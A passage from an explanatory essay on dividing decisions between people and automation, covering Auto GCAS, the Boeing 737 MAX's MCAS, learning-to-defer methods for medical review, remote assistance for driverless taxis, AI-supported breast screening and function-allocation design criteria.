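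The NRC hoped to settle the matter with the revised ANSI/ANS-58.8, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from the time. In 2000 the agency closed the item without new requirements. Its staff concluded that plants had already dealt with the concern through better training, plant-specific simulators and risk studies, and new emergency procedures based on symptoms. With such a procedure, operators can respond to a falling water level before they know which pipe has broken, so they need less time for diagnosis. This is a sensible reason not to automate every action, but none of these improvements helps if an action is needed before anyone can respond.

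### Must a person always have the final word?

The principle that a person must always keep final authority is called human-centered automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic has supported it by requiring drivers to be able to perform all necessary manoeuvres "at all times". Inagaki and Sheridan observe that automatic braking would not be permissible if a human must always be in control.

Designers still receive similar advice. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew 14 design rules from a review of 120 articles. The rules include deferring to people and making technology no more assertive than necessary. They refined the rules with two groups of practitioners, one of eight people and one of thirteen. Such trials can show that designers can use the rules, but not that deferring to people prevents accidents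 when seconds matter.

The best argument for the principle is that computers fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. If a computer can overrule its operator, the operator has to watch it closely on top of their other work. The two may also work against each other. Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to continue the descent without properly cancelling the command. According to Inagaki, the autopilot treated the pilot's force on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger upward force, and the pilot responded by pushing harder.

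But a person who has authority may not have time to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame someone for an accident they had no time to respond to, merely because they were formally in charge. A machine can also act without overruling anyone. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, immediately applied full thrust when warned that they were about to hit the ground, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels they had extended earlier to help the aircraft descend. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by retracting them, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The mechanism would have helped carry out the pilots' decision, so even a strict defender of human authority should have little objection to it.

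### A fighter that recovers by itself

Fighter aircraft are a harder test of the principle because the acceleration in a tight turn can drain blood from the pilot's brain and leave the pilot unconscious. Pilots also become disoriented or distracted and fly working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions of this kind.

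The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 3 miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the system recovered the aircraft. Because the student was unconscious, the probability of the pilot acting on a warning, as used in Inagaki and Sheridan's formula, was zero.

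The system's designers ranked its requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must remain free to fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

In a collision-avoidance system, preventing collisions ranks below avoiding harm and avoiding needless interventions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the technology, explains why. If the system cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because a wrong reading could make it steer a healthy aircraft into the ground. And if it often takes control needlessly, pilots will turn it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing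 nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Suppose a sensitive version could prevent 99 percent of crashes, but a quarter of pilots found it so irritating that they switched it off. It would then prevent about 74 percent. A less sensitive version that prevented 90 percent, and that every pilot left on, would save more people.

Auto GCAS can avoid most needless interventions because it waits until the last moment. A jet diving at 200 metres per second falls 400 metres in the two seconds a pilot might take to respond, so a warning has to come at least that much higher than an automatic pull-up, when the pilot may still be planning to pull up. The automatic system needs only a small buffer, which FAA VAIL Project engineers put at a couple of hundred feet, to cover terrain map errors and computing delays.

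Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010, according to Shapiro. If these were independent trials under realistic conditions, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. The system entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, though the company helped develop the system and some of these pilots might have recovered without it. In one case, the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. Even so, the record is strong evidence that automatic action can save people whom no warning could reach. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

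Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, so it takes final authority only from an unconscious pilot, who could not exercise that authority anyway. The results may not transfer directly to civilian aircraft, which usually cannot climb as steeply. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives slower aircraft at least three possible escapes, a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side, and the computer must choose among them.

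### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX, took control when the pilots were conscious and the aircraft was flying safely. Boeing designed it to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

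Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within about four seconds. Drivers in simulators take over faster than that on average, but they usually received one clear signal. The airline pilots faced several alarms at once, including a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. Even if some crews can deal with such a fault, a safety analysis has to cover those who cannot do so in time.

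The pilots of the 737 MAX formally had final authority. They could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it would start again a few seconds after they stopped. They could also cut the power to the motor and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. A rule that people must always have final authority would not have saved them, because the design already complied with it.

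A check between the two sensors would have helped much more. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS acts on a single sensor, it will push the nose down needlessly about once in 100,000 flights. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce this to about once in 10 billion, if they fail independently. The real improvement would be smaller, because ice or a maintenance error could affect both sensors, but even a modest one would be worthwhile.

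The failures of MCAS therefore do not rule out all automatic action. Auto GCAS switches itself off when it detects unreliable sensor data, acts only when a crash is imminent, and lets the pilot override it. The original MCAS relied on one of two sensors without comparing them, and it kept acting after the pilots had resisted. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always pull the nose back up with the control column. American regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

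## Which cases should a machine refer to a person who can review only a few?

A breast-screening programme can produce more scans than its radiologists have time to read carefully, even though they seldom have to decide within seconds. Deferral means that a machine refers a case to a person instead of deciding it. Review capacity is the number of cases a person can judge in a given period at an acceptable error rate. When a machine decides most cases, the designer has to choose which ones to defer within that capacity.

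### Learning to defer

Researchers call the standard method learning to defer. The system has a classifier, which predicts the right answer for each case, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a scan, and a gate, which settles who decides. The gate's output r is 0 if the classifier's answer stands and 1 if the case goes to a reviewer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the loss, the quantity that training should make as small as possible, as the average over all cases of

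(1 − r) × (classifier's error) + r × (reviewer's error).

The loss on each case is 1 if the agent that decides it is wrong and 0 if that agent is right. It is smallest on average when the gate defers exactly the cases where the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier has a 60 percent chance of being right and the reviewer has a 55 percent chance, the classifier should keep the case, even if the case looks doubtful.

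A computer cannot train on this loss directly, because an error that jumps from 0 to 1 does not show which small adjustment would help. Mozannar and Sontag got around this in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of "defer" on cases that the reviewer got right, and the trained system defers when "defer" scores highest.

The method therefore needs a record of the reviewer's past answers. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a system to adapt to a new reviewer from very few labelled examples (only 20 in one test). Their reviewers were synthetic, always right about some kinds of image and always wrong about the others, and real people's patterns of error are harder to learn.

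### Ten cases and three reviews

The basic loss puts no limit on the number of deferrals and treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a machine has ten cases, a reviewer has time for three, and some errors do more harm than others. On average, reviewing a case prevents harm equal to the machine's chance of error minus the reviewer's, multiplied by the harm of an error in that case.

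| Case | Machine's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Harm of an error | Harm prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 35% | 30% | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 30% | 5% | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 10% | 2% | 100 | 8 |
| 9 | 5% | 10% | 50 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |

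Without any review, the expected harm is 42.7 units. Referring cases 3, 5 and 8 prevents 16 units, although the machine is 90 percent likely to be right about case 8. The more obvious rule of referring the cases where the machine is least sure, which are 1, 2 and 3, prevents only 4 units because cases 1 and 2 are nearly as hard for the reviewer as for the machine. Reviewing all ten cases would prevent 17.6 units, only 1.6 more than reviewing cases 3, 5 and 8, partly because the reviewer would make case 9 worse.

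Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this rule. If the reviewer must take a fixed share of the cases, the best policy is to assign those where the reviewer's expected performance most exceeds the machine's. They measure performance by accuracy and leave unequal harms to later work. In the table, choosing by the gap in accuracy alone would select cases 3, 5 and either 6 or 7, and prevent 9 units of harm.

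Choosing the right cases to refer can greatly improve accuracy even when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine overall. Suppose the reviewer is 20 percentage points more accurate than the machine on 30 percent of cases, 10 points less accurate on the rest, and has time to review 30 percent of all cases. Referring cases at random would lower the system's accuracy by 0.3 points, while referring the cases where the reviewer is more accurate would raise it by 6.

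When cases arrive one at a time, nobody can rank them all before choosing which to refer. Wu and colleagues show that the designer can instead set a threshold and have the machine refer a case only if the expected gain from review exceeds it. In the ten-case example, any threshold between 1 and 3 selects the same three cases. Their method finds the threshold during operation by keeping a running tally for each agent. If the reviewer's share of cases is 30 percent, the reviewer's tally rises by 0.7 with each referral and falls by 0.3, though never below zero, with each case the machine keeps. A higher tally raises the threshold for referral.

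In one experiment, Wu and colleagues tested two classifiers, each trained on images from a different hospital, on images from a third. Assigning images by their content produced fewer errors than random assignment at every split they tried. With an equal split, the error rate was about 23 percent, compared with 16 percent for an optimistic benchmark that assumed advance knowledge of where each classifier did well. They also tested the method on a person's recorded classifications of noisy photographs. However, they assumed that the system receives the right answer immediately after each decision, which is rare in medicine.

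### When referred cases wait

A quota limits how many cases the reviewer gets over time, but a burst of referrals can still create a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for waiting. In its main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer from a language model, 0.25 for a referral, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. The reviewer finishes a case with probability 0.35 each round.

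The best policy refers a case if the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of the referral, including the extra waiting it causes. If n cases are already in the queue and no more will arrive, these figures make the cost of a referral

0.25 + 0.03 × (n + 0.65) / 0.35.

| Cases already in the queue | Refer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
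| 7 | 9% |

If more cases are on the way, the thresholds are at least as strict, because each referral can also delay those that come later.

In the last row, with seven cases in the queue, the policy would let the model give an answer that is 90 percent likely to be wrong, which would be alarming in a hospital. The arithmetic is correct, but the policy allows only accepting the model's answer or referring the case. A safety-critical system needs a third option, such as stopping the robot or postponing the treatment. If the queue is often this long, that is a reason to hire more reviewers or run fewer machines.

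The policy also requires an estimate of how often the model is right, and models often fail to detect their own errors. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as a confidence score. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 medical answers agreed, one model was right 79 percent of the time and a smaller one 68 percent. On the medical questions, a policy that used the score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method, which learns from the reviewer's answers.

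The system learns whether the model was right only when it refers the case to a person. If the model happens to do well on the first few cases at some confidence level, the system may stop referring such cases and never find out that it should have continued. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. However, they assume that experts are never wrong, so their method doesn't account for human error when deciding which cases to refer.

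### A reviewer who gets tired

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a method called FALCON that allows for fatigue. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy w depends on the number of cases n that the reviewer has judged in the session. Accuracy first rises from a starting level S to a peak P, which it reaches after a cases:

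w = S + (P − S)(n/a)².

It then falls towards a floor F:

w = F + (P − F) / (1 + exp(k(n − b))).

The parameter b is the point at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of their example curves, S is 0.8, P is 0.95, F is 0.5 and k is 0.09. In a session of 100 cases, b is then 50, and the reviewer is right about 92 percent of the time after 20 reviews, 73 percent after 50 and 53 percent after 80. If the machine is 80 percent accurate on a case, the case is worth referring after 20 reviews but not after 50 or 80.

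Each referral also makes the reviewer slightly less accurate on later cases. Suppose a reviewer who follows this curve has judged 50 cases and will judge 20 more. Adding one case before those 20 reduces the expected number of right answers among them by about 0.16. The extra referral is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer on the referred case by more than about 16 percentage points.

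For this reason, FALCON treats deferral as a sequence of linked decisions. The gate bases each decision on the current case and the reviewer's workload so far, which together make up the state. Workload goes up by one after each referral and otherwise stays the same. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, searches for the policy that gets the most cases right while keeping the reviewer's share between a lower and an upper limit. If the policy refers too many cases during training, the penalty for each referral rises, and if it refers too few, a second penalty encourages more referrals. To have the machine decide about 40 percent of cases, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues set the limits at 55 and 65 percent. The referral penalty plays much the same role as the price in Wu and colleagues' rule.

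FALCON was compared with four earlier methods on four sets of images. Each method's score is the accuracy of the machine and reviewer together, averaged over every possible split of work between them.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: 100 kinds of everyday object | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Chaoyang: colon tissue, four diagnoses | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Flickr10K: photographs sorted by eight emotions | 63.3 | 64.4 |
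| MiceBone: microscope images, three classes | 84.6 | 86.1 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the reviewer tired. On CIFAR-100, with fatigue patterns it had not specifically trained on, FALCON beat the best earlier method by 2.5 points if the reviewer did not tire, 4.6 points with normal fatigue and 4.2 points with rapid fatigue. If the reviewer did not tire, sharing the work between the person and the machine did no better than giving all of it to one of them.

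All these reviewers were simulated. The program generated each reviewer's answers from a fatigue curve, and FALCON trained on curves of the same mathematical form. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues also tested FALCON with a decline that other researchers had measured in radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the individual answers were still simulated.

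The simulation also leaves out the main difficulty in the ten-case example. At any given workload, the simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every image, so the best image to refer is always the one the machine is most likely to get wrong. Real reviewers find some cases harder than others, and hard cases probably tire them more. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during a session, so the experiments cannot show whether breaks help. FALCON is good evidence that a gate should track a reviewer's workload, but weak evidence about how much a hospital would gain from this.

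### A reviewer whose skill drifts

Fatigue follows different patterns in different people. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Other reviewers improve with practice or recover after lunch.

Their method assumes no particular curve. The gate combines the current case with the reviewer's recent record, which it updates whenever it learns whether a referred case was decided correctly. They tested the gate on answers simulated from the accuracy patterns of three people who had labelled everyday images. It raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a gate that ignored time. When they replayed the people's actual answers in order, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200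 answers per person, the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than a purely simulated reviewer provides, but the three people were not working with the system.

Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the pattern. This helps in medicine, where the correct answer may not be known for years. But a gate that has stopped referring cases to a tired reviewer cannot detect when that reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor staff, and that a machine that wrongly classifies its reviewer as unreliable will take over cases it should not.

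The four approaches deal with different limits.

| Work | Limit on the reviewer | What the gate tracks | Reviewers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed share of cases | Recent referrals and each agent's strengths | Classifiers, language models and recorded human answers |
| Saketos and colleagues | Queue | Queue length and the model's accuracy | Experts who are always right |
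| Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues | Fatigue | Cases reviewed in the session | Simulated |
| Mou and colleagues | Drift in skill | The reviewer's recent record | Simulated, plus replayed human answers |

A real reviewer has all these limits at once, and the limits interact. A long queue encourages people to skip breaks, which makes them more tired and less accurate. Until someone tests a method that handles these limits together on people at work, a designer would do well to rank cases by how much harm review would prevent, cap the number reviewed per session and schedule rest. Those steps need less data than a learned policy and are easier to check.

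### How many robots can one operator supervise?

Robots that ask for help create the same problem of limited capacity. If a robot can work alone for a time T and then needs an operator for a time H, the operator can help T/H other robots while the first one works. The maximum is therefore

1 + T/H.

An operator could supervise ten robots that each run for nine minutes and then need one minute of help.

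This works only if the robots need help at different times. Each of the ten needs help a tenth of the time, and if their needs arise independently, two or more will need help at once 26 percent of the time. With five robots this falls to 8 percent, and with three to 3 percent. The acceptable number of robots depends on what a robot does while it waits. A factory arm that stops loses some production, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

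Driverless taxi companies now use a few people to assist many cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each agent must have covered fewer than 43 cars on the road at once, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if every agent were always busy, they could give the average ride less than two minutes of attention. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, but have since loosened the rule.

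These agents answer questions that a car sends when its software cannot resolve a situation, and the software may reject their advice. Because they do not watch the cars continuously, each agent can serve many more of them, but this offers no protection when a car's software misinterprets the road and sends no question.

Waymo's agents form a pool, so a car can use whichever agent is free, and requests that coincide by chance matter less than they would for a single operator with 43 cars. A pool gives less protection when one event causes many requests. If a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights, 300 cars requested help at once, and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait four minutes for one of the 70 agents.

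Outsiders cannot work out how close the companies are to their limits. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven American companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, nobody can estimate T. The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that the car cannot be relied on to reject bad advice.

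### Breast screening in Sweden

The best field evidence on allocating review comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

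*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a reduction of 45 percent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44 percent.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
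| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most for safety, because it includes cancers that screening missed and that appeared within two years. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. That range excludes the increase of 20 percent or more that Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out.

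The Swedish rule selected scans for a second reader by their risk of cancer, not by the machine's uncertainty. It selected those with a score of 10, which are the most likely to show cancer and the ones where a missed finding does the most harm. This resembles ranking cases by the harm that review prevents, but the rule does not estimate what the second radiologist would add. A drawback is that some cancers receive lower scores. In a separate retrospective study, the version of the software used in the trial gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13 percent would have had only one reader under the Swedish rule.

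The Swedish trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work, because the AI also advised the radiologists, which may have helped them find more cancers. A Korean study supports that possibility, since one radiologist already read each scan and AI advice was associated with a 14 percent higher detection rate. The Swedish result therefore applies to the whole arrangement, in which a person still read every scan, and is not evidence for letting the machine clear 90 percent of women by itself.

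### Dividing cases or advising on all of them

In many systems that combine people and AI, the machine advises on every case and the person makes every final decision, so cases are not divided between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out whether this works. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person decided after receiving the AI's input.

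The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Showing the person an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

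Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Arithmetic on the hotel reviews supports this. If the person and the machine make errors independently, only the machine is right on 33 percent of reviews, and only the person is right on 15 percent. To do better than the machine alone, the person must be more than 2.2 times as likely to overrule it when they disagree and it is wrong as when they disagree and it is right. Someone who overruled it at random in 22 percent of disagreements would reach the 69 percent in the table.

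Dividing the cases removes this problem, because the gate has already determined whose answer counts. It also saves capacity, since the reviewer in the ten-case example would examine three cases instead of ten, and would have no chance to spoil case 9. However, direct comparisons are scarce, and only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, but with so few results the true effect could well be a loss. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that a third option, statistically combining independent human and AI judgements, reliably does better than either alone, though it still requires a person to judge every case.

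The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's models are better than people at more tasks, so the losing combination is probably more common now. The average result still doesn't justify removing people from a reactor control room, because the experiments measured performance on tasks that people and AI could each do alone, and many used paid volunteers instead of experts.

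AI agents that ask permission before they act make their users review every case. A high approval rate is weak evidence that this works, because a user who approves 98 of 100 requests may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. An employer could find out which by inserting a few harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse. If the agent referred only the actions that could do serious damage, the user would have more time for each.

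A weakness of division is that nobody checks the cases the machine keeps. In the ten-case example, the best three referrals reduce the expected harm to 26.7 units, of which 22.7 come from the seven cases the reviewer never sees. A designer can reserve some reviews for a random sample of the cases the machine would otherwise keep. Reviewing one of the seven at random instead of case 3 would raise the expected harm by about 2.8 units, but it could help the designer discover whether the machine's estimated chance of error on those cases is wrong.

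## What general design criteria have researchers and regulators proposed?

A designer can use one rule to settle who brakes in an emergency and another to settle which cases a reviewer sees. In the assembly cell, the designer must also decide whether a person or the robot lifts the housings, restarts the arm after a stop and works out why a part will not fit. Many of the frameworks researchers offer for such choices only classify the possible answers. *To automate or not to automate* describes them as largely descriptive, with little guidance on how or why to assign a task to a person or a machine. Four proposals, however, can be applied as rules.

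### Effects on people first

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that a designer pick a provisional level of automation for each stage of a decision, from gathering information to acting, and then examine how it affects the person. The primary criteria are mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. After that, the designer considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the automation fits in with other systems.

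Automatic lifting in the cell eases the worker's workload but does less to maintain skill, so the designer might have the worker lift a few housings by hand each shift.

This order makes automatic braking harder to judge. A worker who trusts the brakes may reach across the arm more often, and this complacency counts against the brakes. The arguments for them, that the circuit is reliable and that a missed stop could crush a hand, fall under the secondary criteria. A designer who followed the order strictly could reject the brakes before considering that the worker cannot stop the arm in time. The order suits tasks like lifting, which the person could do and where the main concern is what happens if they stop doing it.

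Reliability also matters early because it determines how much harm automation's effects on people do. According to a summary in slides from NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, although people cope better with failures if they can see what the automation is doing.

A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, is stricter. It allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing the person's involvement, awareness or performance. Taken literally, this would rule out using the arm to lift housings, because a worker who no longer lifts is less involved. The standard is more useful if read as requiring designers to show what the person will lose and why the gain is worth it.

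### The kind of thinking a task needs

Cummings's test of whether uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable is part of a wider scheme that starts from the task instead of the person. She uses engineer Jens Rasmussen's scale, which divides behaviour into three types. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft level by correcting small deviations. Rule-based behaviour means recognizing a situation and following the procedure for it. Knowledge-based behaviour means making a plan when no procedure fits. Cummings adds expertise, the judgement that people gain by handling many different failures. A pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has less expertise than one who has dealt with many faults in the same time.

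Uncertainty usually rises along this scale, and the case for automation weakens.

| Type of behaviour | Example in the cell | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Moving a housing along a path, braking when a beam breaks | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Restarting after a stop once set conditions hold | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
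| Knowledge | Working out why a housing will not seat | Use automation to organize and filter the information |
| Expertise | Deciding whether to keep running after an unfamiliar fault | Leave the reasoning to a person, with the machine's help |

A task can change type while someone is doing it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused the airspeed sensors to give false readings. Keeping the aircraft level is normally a matter of skill, but it became a problem the pilots failed to solve. An allocation based on the type of behaviour therefore needs a condition, such as "the robot arm lifts while its position sensors agree".

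Cummings expected collaboration to produce the best results in the middle of the scale. In one experiment she cites, a highly automated team of search robots performed up to 50 percent better with an operator coaching it than it did alone.

Cummings's 2014 advice about knowledge and expertise is dated, because AI models can now do much of the planning and diagnosis she reserved for people. Her questions about sensors and uncertainty remain more relevant, since a model that reasons well can still make mistakes if its camera is dirty.

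Cummings's scheme also has no good solution for hard problems that must be solved immediately, such as when an unexpected object appears in the arm's path. The designer can avoid this by making the first response skill-based, so that the arm stops for anything in its path, which leaves time for diagnosis.

### Making the machine justify its intervention

Cruise control waits for the driver to switch it on, but a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane acts uninvited. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, put the burden of proof on systems that intervene in this way. Such a system may act only if

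safety gain ≥ b × cost to the driver's autonomy.

The number b expresses how much weight the driver's freedom from interference gets, and each side of the rule is a value multiplied by a probability. In their lane-departure example, both sides depend on τ, the time until the car leaves its lane if the driver does not move the wheel:

safety gain = kτ · exp(−τ/m)

cost to autonomy = cτ² · F(τ).

The factor kτ grows with τ because an earlier action leaves more room to correct the car's course. The exponential shrinks as τ grows because an action long before the car reaches the edge is less likely to produce a useful response from the driver or the car. Their product is largest at τ = m, which Goodrich and Boer set at 4 seconds for a warning and 2 seconds for an intervention. On the cost side, cτ² reflects how annoying an early action is, and c is higher for taking the wheel than for a warning.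 F(τ) is the chance that the predicted departure is false, and it approaches 1 for predictions far ahead.

When both sides are divided by τ, the gain falls and the cost rises as τ grows, so the rule produces a single threshold. With values from earlier research, the system should warn the driver when the car is less than 2.03 seconds from crossing the line and take over the steering when it is less than 1.01 seconds from crossing.

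Preserving the driver's autonomy makes driving somewhat less safe. A warning would be most useful 4 seconds before the car leaves its lane, but the system waits until about 2 seconds before to avoid bothering the driver. Goodrich and Boer cite an average response time of 2.5 seconds to an unexpected event on the road, with most drivers taking between 1.5 and 4 seconds. An average driver warned at 2.03 seconds would respond about half a second after the car had left its lane, unless the system had already intervened.

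Another proposed rule is to discard any action if an alternative is safer and no more intrusive, or equally safe and less intrusive. When the car is still far from the line, a warning improves safety more than taking the wheel does and is less intrusive, so the system should not take the wheel, no matter how little the driver would mind.

A designer can choose b by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. In tests with one value of b, a simulated attentive driver had a 6.9 percent chance of a false warning and a 3.7 percent chance of a false intervention. The warning came at 0.76 seconds and the intervention at 0.61. Because there is a half-second lag between nerve and muscle, nobody can use a warning that comes 0.15 seconds before the car acts, so in effect this system can only intervene.

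Goodrich and Boer would let drivers adjust b slightly to suit their preferences. This would be a mistake in the cell. Suppose an injury counts as 100 units of harm and a needless stop as 2, and the camera indicates a 5 percent chance that a hand is in the path. Stopping prevents an expected 5 units of harm from injury. The expected harm from stopping needlessly, weighted by b, is 2 × 0.95 × b. At b = 1 this is 1.9, so the arm stops. If a worker paid per gearbox raised b to 3, it would be 5.7, and the arm would keep moving despite the 5 percent chance of hitting a hand. The employer should fix b for any action that prevents injury and let the worker adjust it only for things like reminders.

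### Counting the work of working together

The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett and her colleagues judge an allocation of functions by the team it creates. Their review, *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, distinguishes taskwork, which the job itself requires, from teamwork, which is needed only because several agents share the job. Each agent must be able to perform all its functions together, including the teamwork. A worker might manage each of three tasks alone (seating bearings, watching the robot arm and answering its requests) but not all three at once.

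*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) sets out measures for eight problems in dividing work between people and automation. Two familiar ones are excessive workload and poor overall performance. The automation may also interrupt people, operate outside the conditions it was built for, make their work unpredictable or stop them adapting to circumstances. The remaining two problems are incoherent roles and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

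Kim (2011), in *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, shows how to measure coherence. The analyst arranges the work in a hierarchy, with broad purposes at the top and specific functions below, and calculates the percentage of entries that belong entirely to one agent. In a flight-deck example with 21 entries, one allocation gave 14 entirely to either the pilot or the automation, a coherence of 67 percent, and another gave 15, or 71 percent.

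The cell has three broad functions, which divide into seven specific ones. Moving housings consists of lifting and positioning them. Assembly consists of seating bearings and tightening bolts. Protecting the worker consists of detecting hands, braking and restarting.

| Allocation | Entries that belong to one agent | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
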